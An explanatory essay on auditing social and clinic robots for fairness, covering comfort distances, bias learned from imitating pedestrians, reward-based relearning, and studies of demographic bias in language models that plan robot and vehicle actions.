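A robot's average success rate can hide the fact that it fails one person every time. In *Hand It Over or Set It Down*, Choi, Chen and colleagues had a real robot deliver a phone, a medicine bottle and a TV remote to eight people with motor impairments, with nine handovers per person. The robot succeeded in 78 percent of handovers overall, but all nine to one man failed, accounting for more than half of the 16 failures. The success rate for the other seven people was 89 percent. The man had a large midsection, which led the software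 to choose a handover point that the arm couldn't reach.

Looking at the worst-off tenth can also reveal a group that nobody thought to name. In the invented clinic, group B makes up only 10 percent of patients. Suppose the auditor ranks 1,000 patients by how far inside their preferred distance the robot comes under the pooled limit of 102 centimeters. The robot would stop an average of 26 centimeters too close to the worst-off hundred. About 61 of them would be from group B. The other 39 would be from group A, and a comparison of group averages would have overlooked them. If the auditor asked the hundred why they wanted more room, many would mention a wheelchair or an assault.

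### People who stay away

An auditor who studies only the people in the waiting room will miss those the robot has driven away. Under the pooled limit, 81 of the 100 patients in group B are uncomfortable. If 40 of them switch to another clinic, 60 patients remain, 19 of whom are comfortable. The group's coverage rises from 19 to 32 percent, although the robot's behavior has not changed.

The clinic should compare its appointment records from before and after the robot arrived. If visits by wheelchair users fall from 50 a month to 30, chance alone probably doesn't explain the drop. The cause could still be a broken elevator rather than the robot, so it helps to compare the figures with those of a similar clinic that has no robot.

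Staff can also phone patients who have stopped coming. They should ask why before they mention the robot, since people may agree with an explanation just because someone suggests it. The auditor should also look for patients who are still registered but send a relative to collect their medicine.

### How a robot learns prejudice

An audit may show that a robot keeps farther away from one group even though nobody programmed it to. Designers often train robots to imitate how people move. If the people being imitated avoid some of their neighbors, the robot can learn to do the same.

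There is some evidence that pedestrians do this. In Dietrich and Sands's *Seeing racial avoidance on New York City streets* (2023), traffic cameras filmed 3,552 pedestrians passing bystanders who were working with the researchers. On average, pedestrians gave Black bystanders about four inches (10 centimeters) more room than white ones. Frese's *Report for the Nature Human Behaviour Mass Reproduction Initiative* gives the difference as 3.43 percent of the sidewalk's width.

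*A comment on "Seeing racial avoidance on New York City streets"* (Legewie, Shiffer-Sebba and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment in Berlin. Pedestrians kept about 15 centimeters farther from Muslim bystanders of Middle Eastern descent, who wore a long religious garment, than from white bystanders in jeans. This result is less certain because some streets showed the opposite pattern, and whether the overall difference was statistically significant depended on the method. The clothes differed too, so the experiment can't separate reactions to ethnicity from reactions to dress.

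A robot that copied these pedestrians would stay an extra 10 or 15 centimeters away from some people. A robot that keeps farther from Black patients will more often stop too far away to hand them a cup. To notice this, an auditor has to measure service as well as comfort, because one who measured only comfort might conclude that the robot treated these patients better than everyone else.

Leaving race and sex out of the training data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Londoño, Hurtado and colleagues point out in *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning* (2022) that software trained on people's walking paths can pick up their gender from the paths alone, even if a human observer couldn't.

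Sometimes designers build the bias into a robot themselves. Hurtado, Londoño and Valada (2021), in *From Learning to Relearning*, examine an existing model that sets a comfort zone for each person based on their gender, their distance from the robot and how familiar they are with it. Under its rules, a woman can never have the smaller zone. The robot learns from people's emotional reactions, but these change only how the model treats familiarity, so it would never come as close to a woman as it might to a man, however pleased she was to see it.

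Hurtado and colleagues propose a remedy in two stages. In the learning stage, the robot imitates people but also has to follow social rules, such as keeping to the right. In the relearning stage, software checks how the robot has actually behaved:

1. The robot logs its encounters, including its distance and speed, any collisions, and how confidently it identified each person.
2. Software sorts the encounters into clusters of similar ones.
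3. It calculates how strongly each cluster is associated with a protected characteristic such as gender, race, age or disability.
4. If an association exceeds a set threshold, the software lowers the robot's reward, the score it tries to maximize in training. The robot then retrains with the new reward.

Suppose half the people a robot meets are women, but women make up 80 percent of a cluster in which the robot stops far away and soon leaves. The software would flag this association and lower the reward for behaving that way. In one of the paper's examples, a hospital robot learns that men have a higher tolerance for pain and starts bringing their medicine later. The clusters would show that men were waiting longer, and retraining would push the robot to prioritize patients by urgency instead.

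An audit could detect unequal treatment, but a person has to judge whether it is unfair. Hurtado and colleagues accept, for example, that a robot may drive at a different speed near older adults. A cluster of wide detours might consist mostly of encounters with wheelchair users who need room to turn, and penalizing those detours would take that room away. The robot rarely has data on people's characteristics, so the auditor would need volunteers willing to disclose them. A robot can also avoid the penalty by keeping far away from everyone.

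The 2021 paper works through imagined cases but doesn't test the method on a robot. The closest later test seems to be *Fairness-Sensitive Policy-Gradient Reinforcement Learning for Reducing Bias in Robotic Assistance* (2023), which uses one model to detect when a robot's help is biased and reinforcement learning to correct the robot during training. That paper covers how a robot assists people, so it remains unclear whether relearning would remove prejudice a robot had picked up from pedestrians.

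### Language models that choose who waits

Some designers use language models to plan a robot's actions because the models seem to have common sense that would be hard to program. The models may also have absorbed people's prejudices. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites US research in which Black pedestrians waited 32 percent longer than white ones for drivers to let them cross.

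To test whether language models do something similar, the researchers prepared 3,157 descriptions of a pedestrian about to cross a road. They made copies that differed only in a personal detail, such as "blind" or "elderly", and asked four models whether the car should stop. Qwen-3, a small open model, stopped 92 percent of the time when the text gave no gender, 61 percent for a woman and 10 percent for a "paralysed" pedestrian. The other models usually stopped for everyone, though Llama-3.1 stopped less often for "paralysed" pedestrians (95 percent) than for other disabled people (at least 99.6 percent).

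Qwen-3 may have inferred that a paralyzed person couldn't be about to cross, so the test may partly measure errors caused by an odd sentence. But a paralyzed person can cross a road in a power wheelchair, so the mistake would be dangerous whatever its cause. Three of the four models were small and the fourth was GPT-4o, so the results may not apply to the best current models. Small models still matter, though, because a car or robot may have to run its model on board.

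In *Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had models choose which of two equally distant staff members a robot carrying a confidential document should go to. The staff members were described as Tom, 25 and Asian, and Mary, 55 and American. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1 consistently chose Mary, so she would have ended up with nearly all the work. Tom and Mary differed in age, gender and origin, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

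The researchers measure unfairness as

*L* = log(largest expected burden / smallest expected burden)

If the work is divided equally, *L* is zero. If Mary gets 90 of 100 documents and Tom gets 10, *L* is log 9, or about 2.2. When the researchers randomly altered the personal details before giving them to the model, the robot divided the work more evenly.

A clinic could often leave such details out. But a route planner needs some personal information, because a route with a step is useless to a wheelchair user. The *VLAN* benchmark (2026) tests whether current models can adapt a route to different robots and to people with visual or mobility impairments, and they still struggle to do so. A language model may therefore treat people differently for no good reason and still ignore differences that matter.

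*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) offers tests for direct discrimination in robot tasks, including how much distance a robot keeps from people. A manufacturer should run such tests on the exact model it installs, and again whenever it changes the model.

### The clinic's options compared

In the invented clinic, the choice of limit affects who is uncomfortable and who goes without handovers. The pooled limit lets the robot come uncomfortably close to most of group B, and the 137-centimeter limit prevents handovers for everyone. Accurate personal limits make nobody uncomfortable, but 69 percent of group B and 7 percent of group A go without handovers because they don't want the robot within the 110 centimeters it needs for one.

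The clinic could instead have the robot put the cup on a table two meters from the patient's chair, for the patient to collect after the robot has left. A table right beside the chair wouldn't help much, because the robot would have to come almost as close as for a handover. Suppose that 5 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B can't get to the table, regardless of their comfort distances. The robot hands these patients their cups if its limit allows, and otherwise a nurse does.

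| Approach | Uncomfortable, group A | Uncomfortable, group B | Need a nurse, group A | Need a nurse, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled limit, 102 cm | 13% | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| Pooled limit with a table | 0.7% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Limit of 137 cm | 0.2% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Limit of 137 cm with a table | 0% | 0% | 5% | 40% |
| Personal limits | 0% | 0% | 7% | 69% |
| Personal limits with a table | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 28% |

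The table improves every approach. With the pooled limit, it cuts the number of uncomfortable patients from about 200 in 1,000 to fewer than 40. With personal limits, it cuts the number who need a nurse from 129 to 31. But most of the patients who are still uncomfortable or still need a nurse are in group B, because more patients in that group can't fetch their own cups.

Experiments suggest that many people would rather a robot put objects on a table than hand them over directly. In *Placing Objects on Table Is Preferred over Direct Handovers* (2025), all 15 students preferred the table when they were busy, and 73 percent did even when they weren't. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which most visually impaired participants preferred a table because objects on it were easier to find.

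The eight people with motor impairments in Choi and colleagues' experiment were evenly divided between preferring that the robot put objects on a table and preferring that it hand them over. The robot succeeded in 97 percent of its table deliveries, and some participants liked being able to pick things up in their own time. Others preferred handovers because they didn't have to reach as far. The table stood right beside the chair, and the researchers excluded people with severe arm impairments, so a table two meters away would probably suit fewer disabled patients. The clinic should therefore let patients choose.

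### Rival standards of fairness

Which approach is fairest depends on the standard of fairness. Equal coverage means the limit respects the comfort distances of the same share of each group. Equal service means the robot serves the same share of each group. Priority to the worst off means choosing the approach under which the worst-off people are as well off as possible.

Without a table, personal limits give equal coverage because everyone in both groups is comfortable, but the robot serves 93 percent of group A and only 31 percent of group B. Under the pooled limit, the robot serves both groups equally, but coverage is very unequal.

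A better-designed limit wouldn't resolve this conflict as long as the robot hands over every cup, because most of group B want the robot farther away than a handover allows. To serve both groups equally, the robot must either crowd people in group B or refuse cups to people in group A who would happily take them. Without crowding anyone, it could serve the groups equally only by serving 31 percent of each. The clinic would then have to turn away another 62 percent of group A, which wouldn't help anyone in group B.

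A robot locked in a closet would meet both standards of equality, because it would neither crowd nor serve anyone. Equality alone can't be the goal if a clinic can achieve it by making some people worse off and nobody better off, which philosophers call the leveling-down objection. The 137-centimeter limit without a table comes close to leveling down. It provides equal service only because nobody gets a cup from the robot, though it spares most of group B some discomfort.

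Priority to the worst off avoids this problem, but the clinic has to decide what counts as worst. If being frightened is worse than waiting for a nurse, personal limits are better than the pooled limit. If no nurse is on duty at night, some patients would go without medicine under personal limits, and the pooled limit may be better. Under a strict version of this standard, 129 people waiting for a nurse is no worse than 31, as long as the longest wait is the same. A moderate version gives extra weight to the worst off but still counts everyone, so it supports adding the table.

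The conflict is also less severe if equal service means getting medicine on time, whoever brings it. With personal limits and a table, only 31 patients in 1,000 need a nurse. Serving them takes a nurse about half an hour, compared with almost 17 hours for everyone. The clinic can use some of the time saved to serve those 31 first, so that they don't wait longer than anyone else.
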